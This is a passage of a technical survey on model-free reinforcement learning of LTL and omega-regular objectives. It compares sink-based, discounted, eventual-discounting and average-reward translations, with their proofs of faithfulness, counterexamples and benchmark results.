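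*New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) extends the direct construction of LDBAs to formulas with past operators, such as "since" and "previously". These operators add no expressive power, but they can make a formula exponentially shorter. The construction also creates states only when they are needed. This suits a learner, which may never reach many of the automaton's states in its environment.

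Each automaton state gives the learner another copy of the environment to explore. A Q-learning table on the product has an entry for every combination of environment state, automaton state and action, plus entries for the jumps, and the convergence theorem requires the agent to keep visiting all of them. In the traffic example of Sadigh and colleagues, 320 environment states and 37 automaton states gave 11,840 product states. Their 5 × 5 grid had 150 product states, six for each cell. Hahn and colleagues later used the same grid with a three-state LDBA, which halves the product. Across their 21 test problems, the automata had between 1 and 25 states, far below the theoretical worst case.

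The environment behaves identically in every copy because the automaton does not affect it, so each step the agent takes provides information about the same step in all the other copies. Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm exploits this by pooling its counts of observed transitions across the copies. A Q-learner can do something similar without counts. It can use the known automaton to work out the step's effect from each automaton state, then update all the corresponding table entries.

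## Turning acceptance into reward: the sink, the discount and the threshold

With an automaton that is good for MDPs, the agent's task on the product is to take accepting transitions infinitely often with the highest possible probability. Q-learning cannot work on this condition directly, because it needs a numerical reward after every step. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) sets two requirements for a scheme that supplies these rewards. The scheme is faithful if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, and effective if common learning algorithms find such a policy quickly and reliably. Faithfulness can be proved mathematically, but effectiveness also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, so establishing it takes experiments. The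 two requirements often conflict, because the settings that make a scheme faithful tend to slow learning.

### A fixed reward for every accepting transition

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition and 0 for all other transitions. It is not faithful, because in Environment A it gives "risky" a higher value than "steady" under both average and discounted reward, as computed earlier.

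A small change to the environment makes the role of the discount factor clearer. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use a version in which "steady" leads straight to the state labelled $g$ and returns there at every second step. Multiplying all values by $1-\gamma$ puts them between 0 and 1. "Steady" is then worth

$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\ldots) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma},$$

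and "risky" is worth 0.6. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the agent chooses correctly, since "steady" is worth 0.67, but only because its first reward is certain and the later ones hardly count. Above $\gamma = 2/3$ it chooses "risky", and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the value of "steady" falls to 0.5. Raising the discount factor is the usual remedy for a short-sighted agent, and here it causes the error. (Voloshin and colleagues describe the failure as independent of $\gamma$ whenever the risky action succeeds with a probability $\alpha$ above 1/2. Their own formula gives it only for $\gamma > (1-\alpha)/\alpha$.)

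In 2019 Hasanbeig, Abate, Kroening and colleagues combined a reward of this type with limit-deterministic automata. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) describe it as a constant reward for accepting states with a constant discount factor, and call it technically flawed. Hahn and colleagues agree that it is not correct in general, but say it usually works well in practice. That is plausible, because the error arises only when the agent can get more frequent rewards by accepting a lower chance of success, which is not possible in many test problems.

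### A jump to a rewarded sink

Hahn and colleagues removed the dependence on frequency by turning the Büchi condition into a reachability problem. They add one new state $t$, the sink, to the product and choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Every accepting transition now leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues as before with probability $\zeta$:

$$P^{\zeta}(x,a,x') = \begin{cases} \zeta\,P^{\times}(x,a,x') & \text{if the transition is accepting,}\\ P^{\times}(x,a,x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

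with the missing probability going to $t$. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the sink and nothing before that, so its expected total reward is the probability of ever reaching the sink.

Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions therefore reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart they are, while a run with only $k$ of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^k$. In Environment A, "steady" reaches the sink with probability 1 and "risky" with probability 0.6, for every $\zeta$.

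The learner can simulate the jump without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. After each step it updates the automaton and checks whether the transition was accepting. If so, with probability $1-\zeta$ it records a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and otherwise it records 0 and continues. Because the sink ends the episode, the method suits episodic tasks rather than the continuing tasks for which Kazemi and colleagues use average reward.

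The patrol robot is a useful check. Its accepting transitions are those that leave the charger while the robot has never touched the stairwell. With "careful" it keeps returning to the charger, so it reaches the sink with probability 1. With "fast" it has a 0.1 chance of entering the stairwell on each trip and violates the specification with probability 1. Its probability $p$ of reaching the sink first satisfies

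$$p = 0.9\,\big[(1-\zeta) + \zeta p\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.9\,(1-\zeta)}{1-0.9\,\zeta}.$$

This is 0.47 at $\zeta = 0.9$ and 0.08 at $\zeta = 0.99$, although the true satisfaction probability is 0. The sink overestimates the value of "fast" because the robot may win on one of its early visits to the charger. The sink still ranks the two actions correctly.

### Why the sink gives the right ranking

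The proof of Hahn and colleagues compares deterministic memoryless policies on the product. Under such a policy $\sigma$, the run ends with probability 1 in a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC), a set of states that it cannot leave and in which it can get from every state to every other. A BSCC is accepting if it contains an accepting transition and rejecting if it does not. Let $a^{\sigma}_s$ be the probability that a run from state $s$ is accepting, and $p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta)$ the probability that it reaches the sink. Four facts follow:

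- If $s$ lies in a rejecting BSCC, then $p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta) = 0$, because the run takes no more accepting transitions.
- If $s$ lies in an accepting BSCC, then $p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta) = 1$, because the run takes accepting transitions until one of them leads to the sink.
- $p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta) \ge a^{\sigma}_s$ for every $s$. Runs that would be accepting reach the sink with probability 1, and some runs that would fail reach it too.
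- If $p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta) = 1$, then $a^{\sigma}_s = 1$. If the run could get from $s$ to a rejecting BSCC, it would do so with positive probability without jumping to the sink on the way.

The sink can therefore only overrate a policy, and the next step bounds by how much. Let $f^{\sigma}_s$ be the expected number of accepting transitions that the run takes before it enters a BSCC. This number is finite, because a finite Markov chain needs only finitely many steps on average to enter one. A run that is going to fail can reach the sink only through these early accepting transitions. If there are $k$ of them, the chance of a jump is $1-\zeta^k$, which is at most $k(1-\zeta)$. Averaging over all runs gives

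$$a^{\sigma}_s \;\le\; p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta) \;\le\; a^{\sigma}_s + (1-\zeta)\,f^{\sigma}_s .$$

As $\zeta$ approaches 1, the sink probability approaches the satisfaction probability. For a correct ranking, $\zeta$ does not have to go all the way. Let $\sigma^*$ be an optimal policy, and let $\delta$ be the gap between its satisfaction probability and that of the best policy that is not optimal. The gap is positive because a finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest value of $f^{\sigma}_s$ over all these policies and all states. The threshold theorem then needs only the condition

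$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max} < \delta .$$

Under this condition, every policy $\sigma$ that is not optimal satisfies

$$p^{\sigma}_s(\zeta) \;\le\; a^{\sigma}_s + (1-\zeta)f_{\max} \;<\; a^{\sigma}_s + \delta \;\le\; a^{\sigma^*}_s \;\le\; p^{\sigma^*}_s(\zeta),$$

so it does not maximise the probability of reaching the sink. A policy that does maximise it is optimal for the Büchi condition on the product, and hence for the specification in the original environment.

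The number $f_{\max}$ measures how many accepting transitions a run can take before it is settled whether the run will be accepted, and $\delta$ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best and second-best policies. Environments are hard when $f_{\max}$ is large or $\delta$ is small. The same inequalities imply that, even when $\zeta$ is below the threshold, a policy that maximises the sink probability falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}$.

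If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, $\zeta$ does not have to exceed a threshold. That policy reaches the sink with probability 1, so all reward-optimal policies do too, and by the fourth fact they satisfy the specification with probability 1. Every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 is therefore correct for the patrol robot and Environment A.

A learner can fail to tell two actions apart even when the reward ranks them correctly. Suppose one action leads through 20 accepting transitions to a dead end, and another leads to success with probability 1. At $\zeta = 0.5$, the first action has a sink probability of $1-0.5^{20}$, which differs from 1 by less than one in a million. Hahn and colleagues observed this effect in a model with two such chains. With a small $\zeta$, Q-learning assigned both actions the same value after 20,000 episodes, and the policy that mixed them succeeded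 half the time. With a larger $\zeta$, the success probability rose to 1.

### Environment B: the threshold depends on the environment

The choice of $\zeta$ becomes critical when no policy can succeed with probability 1. Environment B is a small example, again with the specification $\mathsf{GF}g$. In the unlabelled initial state, the agent chooses between "coin" and "leaky". "Coin" leads with probability 0.5 to an absorbing state labelled $g$ and otherwise to a dead end. "Leaky" leads to a state labelled $g$, where at every step the agent stays with probability $1-e$ and falls into a dead end with probability $e$.

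"Coin" has satisfaction probability 0.5. "Leaky" has satisfaction probability 0 for every positive $e$, since the agent falls out of the loop sooner or later. But it sees $g$ on average $1/e$ times before that, and each time it gets a chance to reach the sink. From the loop, its sink probability $x$ satisfies

$$x = (1-\zeta) + \zeta(1-e)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta(1-e)}.$$

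For $e = 0.001$ the worthless loop scores 0.99 at $\zeta = 0.9$, 0.91 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and 0.09 at $\zeta = 0.9999$. "Coin" scores 0.5 throughout. The agent makes the right choice only if $x < 0.5$, which means

$$\zeta > \frac{1}{1+e},$$

or about 0.9990 in this case. The sufficient condition is somewhat stricter. Here $f_{\max} = 1/e = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.5$, so it requires $\zeta > 0.9995$.

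No fixed $\zeta$ works in every environment, because "leaky" looks better than "coin" whenever $e$ is smaller than $(1-\zeta)/\zeta$. The agent cannot rule this out in advance because it does not know $e$. All other discounted translations also need parameters that depend on the environment, a theorem covered with the other impossibility results in a later section. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that although existing methods have optimality guarantees, it is unclear in practice how to choose the parameters on which those guarantees depend.

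Setting $\zeta$ extremely close to 1 makes rewards rare. Even a perfect policy needs on average $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting transitions before it receives its single reward. With $\zeta = 0.9999$ and episodes of 80 steps, fewer than 1% of episodes can end with a reward, even if every step is accepting. The other episodes give the learner no sign that it is doing well.

### The learner's own discount factor

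The sink reward is undiscounted, but the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Hahn and colleagues show with a small example that this requirement matters. In one state, action $b$ leads back to the same state without an accepting transition. Action $a$ takes an accepting transition, then either returns to the state or leads to a dead end, with equal probability. Let $\zeta$ and the step size $\alpha$ both be 0.5, $\gamma = 1$, and all initial table entries be 0.

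Suppose the agent tries $a$ in $n$ episodes and happens to reach the sink every time, so that $Q(a)$ is $1-2^{-n}$. If the agent then tries $b$ repeatedly, $Q(b)$ rises towards the same value, because the new estimate for $b$ is the larger of $Q(a)$ and $Q(b)$. Later failures of $a$ will lower $Q(a)$, but nothing can lower $Q(b)$, which may stay close to 1 although the state's true value is below 3/4. With $\gamma < 1$, the new estimate for $b$ is $\gamma$ times the larger entry, so an exaggerated value shrinks with each update.

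A discount factor below 1 also breaks ties. Without discounting, in a state with one accepting loop and one non-accepting loop, both actions have a sink value of 1, because an agent that takes the non-accepting loop once can still take the accepting loop afterwards. But an agent that chooses the non-accepting loop every time never reaches the sink. Hahn and colleagues dealt with such ties by having the final policy choose at random among all actions with the highest value.

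The discount factor must be high enough, or the agent's choice again depends on frequency. In Environment A with $\zeta = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sink reward is 0.041 for "steady" and 0.050 for "risky", so the agent wrongly prefers "risky". At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the values are 0.98 and 0.59. A high enough discount factor works in general because of a classical result about Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal for all discount factors above some $\lambda_0 < 1$. If the expected total reward is finite under every policy, every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total.

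The known general bound on $\lambda_0$ is of little practical help. For an MDP with $n$ states whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators up to $M$, a discount factor above

$$1 - \frac{1}{(n!)^2\, 2^{2n+3} M^{2n^2}}$$

is always enough. With five states and $M = 10$, this differs from 1 by less than $10^{-58}$. Far lower values work in most environments, but the agent has no general way to tell which. The order of the limits matters as well. The learner has to let the step size shrink at a fixed $\gamma$, so that the table converges, and only then move $\gamma$ towards 1. In the reverse order it runs into the problems of $\gamma = 1$.

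### Earlier rewards with the same ranking

The long wait for the sink reward led Hahn and colleagues to two variants that pay earlier. The first keeps the sink but pays 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to the sink. Since each accepting transition leads there with probability $1-\zeta$, and the run can enter the sink only once,

$$\Pr(\text{sink}) = (1-\zeta)\cdot\mathbb{E}(\text{number of accepting transitions before the run ends}).$$

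The expected total reward is therefore the sink probability multiplied by a constant, so both schemes rank all policies in the same way and the threshold theorem still holds. This is the same reward that failed in Environment A, except that the run can now end at each accepting transition. On average, "steady" collects $1/(1-\zeta)$ rewards before the run ends, and the lucky branch of "risky" collects the same number faster.

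A drawback of the variant is that the number of rewards varies widely between runs. In an accepting component at $\zeta = 0.99$, it averages 100, with a standard deviation almost as large. Q-learning handles such noise badly because it takes the maximum over uncertain estimates. In Hahn and colleagues' experiments, it overestimated the value of the initial state by a factor of up to about 3.5.

The second variant removes the sink and with it the random ending. The first accepting transition pays 1, the next pays $\zeta$, the next $\zeta^2$, and so on. Steps that are not accepting pay nothing and do not reduce later rewards. A run with $n$ accepting transitions thus earns

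$$1+\zeta+\ldots+\zeta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta}.$$

This replaces the random ending with its average effect. The reward after $i$ accepting transitions is $\zeta^i$, which is the probability that a run survives $i$ accepting transitions in the version with the sink. The expected reward is therefore the same, without the noise from the random ending.

All three schemes compute the same quantity up to a constant factor. If $N$ is the number of accepting transitions that a run on the original product would take, and $\zeta^{\infty}$ counts as 0, this quantity is

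$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\zeta^{N}\big].$$

The satisfaction probability is the probability that $N$ is infinite. The two differ in environment B because, under "leaky", $N$ is always finite but often so large that $\zeta^N$ is close to 0.

A learner does not have to remember how many rewards it has already received. It can pay 1 at every accepting transition and apply the factor $\zeta$ to everything that comes later. Including the learner's own discount factor, the update after an accepting transition from $x$ to $x'$ is

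$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\big[\,1 + \zeta\gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')\,\big],$$

and after any other transition

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a').$$

Standard software may need a small change for this, since many implementations assume that the discount factor is the same at every step.

### Two discount factors

A scheme with two discount factors already existed. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, pay $1-\gamma_B$ in every accepting state and discount later rewards by $\gamma_B$ there. In all other states they pay nothing and discount by a larger factor $\gamma$. They prove that the value of each policy approaches its satisfaction probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1, provided that

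$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0 .$$

A simple cycle explains this condition. Suppose that a run visits an accepting state at every $n$-th step forever. Its value $v$ at that state satisfies $v = (1-\gamma_B) + \gamma_B\gamma^{n-1}v$, so

$$v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^{\,n-1}} \approx \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}$$

when both factors are close to 1. The value should be 1 for every $n$, and it approaches 1 only if the ratio vanishes. If the two factors are equal, $v$ is close to $1/n$, which is the frequency of accepting visits, and the error of the fixed reward is back. One suitable choice is $1-\gamma = (1-\gamma_B)^2$, for example $\gamma_B = 0.99$ with $\gamma = 0.9999$.

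The ratio is not the only thing that matters, because $\gamma_B$ must also approach 1. In Environment B the value of the leaky loop is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B(1-e)},$$

whatever the value of $\gamma$. This is the sink formula with $\gamma_B$ in place of $\zeta$, and the agent again chooses correctly only if $\gamma_B > 1/(1+e)$. If $\gamma_B$ stays at 0.99, the loop keeps its value of 0.91 for $e = 0.001$, no matter how close $\gamma$ comes to 1.

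This agreement is expected, because Hahn and colleagues show that their biased discount, combined with a learner that discounts by $\gamma$, is equivalent to the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B = \zeta\gamma$. They prefer their own formulation because $\zeta$ serves only to make the reward faithful and $\gamma$ only to make the learning algorithm converge. Bozkurt and colleagues had objected that, with the sink, Q-learning may settle on a wrong solution when the discounting is absent or unsuitable. For instance, if all values start at 1, it may never lower them. This objection is valid for $\gamma = 1$, but not for the sink with a suitable discount factor.

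If both discount factors are fixed below 1, an agent can compute in advance how many samples it needs to find, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy for the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. Their proof relies on rewards beyond some finite horizon contributing almost nothing, so that runs that agree up to this horizon have nearly equal values. LTL objectives do not have this property in general, and they had shown earlier that such objectives are not learnable in this sense. A policy that is nearly optimal for the discounted reward may therefore do poorly on the specification unless the discount factors suit the environment. In Environment B, for example, an agent can learn with near certainty that "leaky" has a discounted value of 0.91, and choose it because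 of that value.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues use a single discount factor $\gamma$ and apply it only in accepting states, a method they call eventual discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. The formula is the same as for the biased discount from 2020, with $\gamma$ replacing $\zeta$ and accepting states replacing accepting transitions. Their theoretical contribution is an explicit error bound for every $\gamma$.

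Let $V_\pi$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ under eventual discounting. Let $O_\pi$ be the expected number of visits to accepting states in those runs of $\pi$ that violate the specification. Then

$$\big|(1-\gamma)V_\pi - \Pr(\pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi)\big| \;\le\; \log\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big)\, O_\pi .$$

Runs that satisfy the specification visit accepting states infinitely often and earn exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the whole error comes from failing runs. Applying the bound to the best policy and to the learned one gives a guarantee for the latter. The satisfaction probability of a policy that maximises $V_\pi$ falls short of the best possible by at most

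$$2\log\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi .$$

In Environment B with $e = 0.001$, the supremum over deterministic policies is 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is about 20, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the bound is 0.2. The only possible loss in this environment is 0.5, so a bound of 0.2 guarantees that the agent chooses correctly. The inequalities in the proof for the sink contain a similar bound, $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}$, without the factor of 2.

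The supremum can be infinite if the class of policies is infinite. For example, suppose the agent can stay in an accepting loop or leave it for a dead end. A policy that leaves with probability $\eta$ at each step fails with probability 1, but only after about $1/\eta$ visits, and $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small. Voloshin and colleagues write that such policies are indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". In finite environments, they avoid the problem by considering only deterministic policies. There are finitely many of these, and at least one is always optimal. For continuous state spaces, they leave open the conditions under which the supremum is finite.

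Eventual discounting still gives the agent no signal until it first reaches an accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues therefore replay each observed step from every state of the automaton, using the technique described earlier for sharing experience between copies of the environment. If the task is to visit yellow and red regions in turn, for example, the agent can learn to get from yellow to red before it can reliably reach yellow. The replayed data also include every possible jump of the automaton. Single steps are enough for Q-learning, but policy-gradient methods need complete alternative runs because they adjust the policy directly using the returns of whole runs.

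### Several solutions when one discount factor is 1

Under eventual discounting, the discount factor outside accepting states is exactly 1. Xuan and colleagues found that several other recent papers that use two discount factors also allow $\gamma = 1$, and that the values may then no longer be unique. Q-learning and related methods look for numbers that solve the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For a fixed policy and the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues, it reads

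$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B + \gamma_B \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,V(s') & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting,}\\[2pt] \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Their counterexample has three states. From $s_1$ the agent can go to $s_2$, an accepting state with a loop, or to $s_3$, a non-accepting state with a loop. The equation for $s_2$ has the single solution $V(s_2) = 1$. At $\gamma = 1$ the equation for $s_3$ is $V(s_3) = V(s_3)$, which any value satisfies, as with the dead end of Environment A. If the learner settles on $V(s_3) = 2$, the agent will choose the dead end $s_3$ over $s_2$.

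Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the equation's only solution if $\gamma < 1$, or if $\gamma = 1$ and the values in all rejecting BSCCs are fixed at 0. For $\gamma < 1$, applying the equation shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions, so they must be equal. For $\gamma = 1$, they consider the chain only when it visits an accepting state. The discount between two such visits is $\gamma_B$, so differences still shrink, and the values of the accepting states determine those of all other states from which the run can reach one. A rejecting BSCC has no such visits, so differences there do not shrink and the values must be fixed separately.

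Starting the table at 0 meets this condition when evaluating a fixed policy, since no reward ever enters a rejecting BSCC. It is not enough for Q-learning, which compares actions while it learns. In the example with actions $a$ and $b$, all entries started at 0 and always choosing $b$ makes the state a rejecting BSCC, yet $Q(b)$ picked up a positive value from $Q(a)$. Setting $\gamma$ slightly below 1 is safer, but it again raises the question of how close to 1 it must be.

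*Mungojerrie (2021)* describes the software that Hahn and colleagues use in their experiments. It lists several of these schemes as built-in options and describes all but one of the software's translations as faithful. The table shows the conditions for such guarantees.

| Scheme | Reward | Parameters | What is proved | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanbeig, Abate, Kroening and co-authors | constant in accepting states | one discount factor | not faithful in general | prefers frequent success to likely success, as in Environment A |
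| Sink (Hahn and colleagues) | 1 on reaching the sink | $\zeta$ | faithful if $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} < \delta$; for every $\zeta$ if some policy succeeds with probability 1 | Environment B if $\zeta \le 1/(1+e)$; late rewards |
| Total reward (Hahn and colleagues) | 1 per accepting transition until the sink | $\zeta$ | same ranking of policies as the sink | Environment B as for the sink; noisy returns, overestimated by Q-learning |
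| Biased discount (Hahn and colleagues) | 1, $\zeta$, $\zeta^2$, … for successive accepting transitions | $\zeta$ | same ranking of policies as the sink | Environment B as for the sink |
| Two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | $1-\gamma_B$ in accepting states | $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma$ | values approach satisfaction probabilities as both factors approach 1, $\gamma$ much faster | Environment B if $\gamma_B \le 1/(1+e)$; several Bellman solutions if $\gamma = 1$ |
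| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | 1 in accepting states, with discounting only there | $\gamma$ | loss of at most $2\log(1/\gamma)\sup_\pi O_\pi$ | Environment B if $\gamma \le 1/(1+e)$; several Bellman solutions |

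## Translation to average reward

Every faithful scheme in the previous section has a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown environment. Average reward has no discount factor to set. It also ignores any finite beginning of a run, which suits a specification such as $\mathsf{GF}g$, whose truth depends only on the infinite remainder. In one long run, a discounting agent can approximate this only with a discount factor near 1. According to Kazemi and colleagues, such a discount factor makes learning slow and unstable, and can bring the values of good and bad actions so close together that a neural network cannot separate them.

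Average reward alone, however, is not faithful. As Environment A showed, it depends on how often accepting transitions occur. It also ignores the beginning of a run, which is a problem if the specification requires something that happens only once. Kazemi and colleagues restrict the environment and the specification so that neither problem matters. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps all omega-regular objectives and uses a reward with memory.

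### Absolute liveness and communicating environments

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022) published the restricted approach in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and their 2026 journal article extends it. The approach requires the environment to be communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other with positive probability. The patrol robot's building is communicating because the robot can reach the charger and the stairwell from the hall and can always return. Environments A and B are not communicating because they have dead ends.

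They also require an absolute liveness specification, which means that some run satisfies it and that adding any finite sequence of steps to the start of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. An LTL formula $\varphi$ meets this requirement if and only if it is satisfiable and equivalent to $\mathsf{F}\varphi$.

| Specification | Absolute liveness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}g$ | yes | extra steps cannot remove the later $g$ |
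| $\mathsf{GF}g$, $\mathsf{FG}g$ | yes | only the infinite remainder matters |
| $a \vee \mathsf{F}b$ | no | a run with $a$ at the start and no $b$ fails after an extra first step with neither |
| $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}a)$ | no | a run with no requests and no answers fails after an extra request |
| $\mathsf{G}\neg b$ | no | one extra $b$ violates it |

The class contains formulas that need arbitrarily many priorities in a parity automaton, but it excludes any requirement that a bad start can cause to fail. Kazemi and colleagues point out that $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ is an absolute liveness specification for every satisfiable $\varphi$, so a user can always ask for $\varphi$ to hold eventually. For the patrol robot, this turns "never touch the stairwell" into "touch it only finitely often". The weaker requirement is not enough for a user who needs the original, but an agent that explores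 in a single life could hardly learn the original, since one early visit to the stairs violates it for good.

Under both restrictions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If any policy can satisfy the objective with positive probability, the product has an accepting end component that the agent can reach with probability 1, and what happens before the agent reaches it does not affect satisfaction. The difficulty of Environment B therefore cannot arise. The sink from the previous section would also rank policies correctly here for every $\zeta$, but it relies on restarting the environment.

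### Resetting the automaton

An agent can learn from a single run only if it can recover from its mistakes, and in the product it may be unable to recover even if the environment is communicating. Kazemi and colleagues give the example $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}\neg a$, whose automaton has one accepting state for each disjunct and no path between them, so an agent that commits to the wrong disjunct can never try the other.

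Their remedy is an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state $q_0$ and leaves the environment as it is. The agent can always take this action, because the automaton is part of its own software. The rewards are

$$r = \begin{cases} c < 0 & \text{for a reset of the automaton,}\\ 1 & \text{for an accepting transition,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The product is now communicating. To get from any product state to any other, the agent first goes to the environment's initial state $s_0$, whatever state the automaton ends up in. It then resets the automaton, which puts the product in $(s_0, q_0)$. From there, the agent can reach every product state.

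Finitely many resets do no harm. If the automaton accepts the part of the run after the last reset, absolute liveness guarantees that the whole run satisfies the specification. Infinitely many resets prove nothing, so the penalty must deter them. Let $f_{\min}$ be the smallest long-run frequency of resets among the deterministic memoryless policies on the product that never stop resetting. If $c < -1/f_{\min}$, such a policy with reset frequency $f$ has an average reward of at most

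$$f c + (1-f) \;<\; -1 + (1-f) \;=\; -f \;<\; 0.$$

A policy that eventually stops resetting earns an average reward of at least 0, so an optimal policy stops resetting. An optimal policy also earns the same average wherever its run settles, since otherwise it could move from where the average is lower to where it is higher. If this average is positive, the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often with probability 1. The agent still prefers accepting components where these transitions are more frequent, but a run that settles in any accepting component satisfies the specification with probability 1. If the best average is 0, no policy can satisfy the specification, and all policies are equally good.

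This argument covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. Suppose the specification is $\mathsf{FG}a$ and the agent can move freely between a state labelled $a$ and one without that label. A policy with unlimited memory can stay in the first state for one step, leave and reset, stay for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. Its average reward approaches 1, the best possible, although it violates the specification. Standard learning algorithms do not produce such policies, but the scheme is still not strictly faithful, because some reward-optimal policies are not optimal for the specification.

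### The convergence theorem

For learning, Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, a model-free algorithm that Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton introduced in 2021. Besides the table $Q$, it keeps an estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, it computes the error

$$\delta = r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a),$$

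adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(x,a)$ and adds $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The table thus records how much better or worse than average the agent does after each action.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $c$, this algorithm converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. The agent builds the product as it goes and doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or which transitions are possible. It does need the labels, the automaton and a guarantee that the environment is communicating. It also needs $c$ to be a sufficiently harsh penalty but, as with $\zeta$, it cannot calculate a suitable value in advance, because $f_{\min}$ depends on the environment.

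The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning adds two conditions to ordinary Q-learning's requirements on step sizes and exploration. The agent must update all state-action pairs with comparable frequency, and the Bellman equation for average reward must have only one solution, up to an added constant. Automaton resets do not ensure that the solution is unique. In the earlier example, where an agent earns 1 for staying in either of two states and 0 for switching, the values of the two states can differ by any amount up to 1. Kazemi and colleagues cite a later result by Wan and Sutton for a wider class of environments, which would cover this case.

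That class consists of the weakly communicating MDPs, which may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. In the 2026 version, Kazemi and colleagues extend their method to this class, but only for specifications whose truth also does not change when a finite beginning of the run is removed, such as $\mathsf{GF}g$. $\mathsf{F}g$ shows why this restriction is needed. If $g$ occurs only in a yard that the robot leaves through a one-way door, a robot that resets its automaton after passing through the door can never satisfy it again.

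### Comparison with discounted methods

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with Hahn and colleagues' sink method and Bozkurt and colleagues' method with two discount factors, both trained with Q-learning. In the first experiment, no method could restart the environment. For each method and benchmark, they sampled 200 settings of the learning parameters and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many benchmarks, every setting of the discounted methods produced a policy with satisfaction probability 0. On every benchmark, some settings of the new method, but far from all, produced a policy with satisfaction probability 1.

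The result supports the combination of automaton resets and average reward but does not separate their effects. The discounted methods ran on the ordinary product, where a wrong commitment is permanent. To support their broader conclusion that average reward suits continuing tasks better, Kazemi and colleagues would need to test the discounted methods with automaton resets too.

In the second experiment, only the discounted methods could restart the environment, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned all parameters by hand. The table gives the average learning times in seconds for five of the ten benchmarks.

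| Benchmark | Environment states | Product states | Average reward with automaton resets | Sink | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Of the ten benchmarks, the new method was fastest on three and slowest on three, including the two largest. These results are respectable for an agent that had to recover from every mistake by itself. A penalty of $-1$ was enough on eight benchmarks, but "adverse" needed $-150$, so the choice of the penalty $c$ matters in practice.

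### Adding a mean-payoff objective

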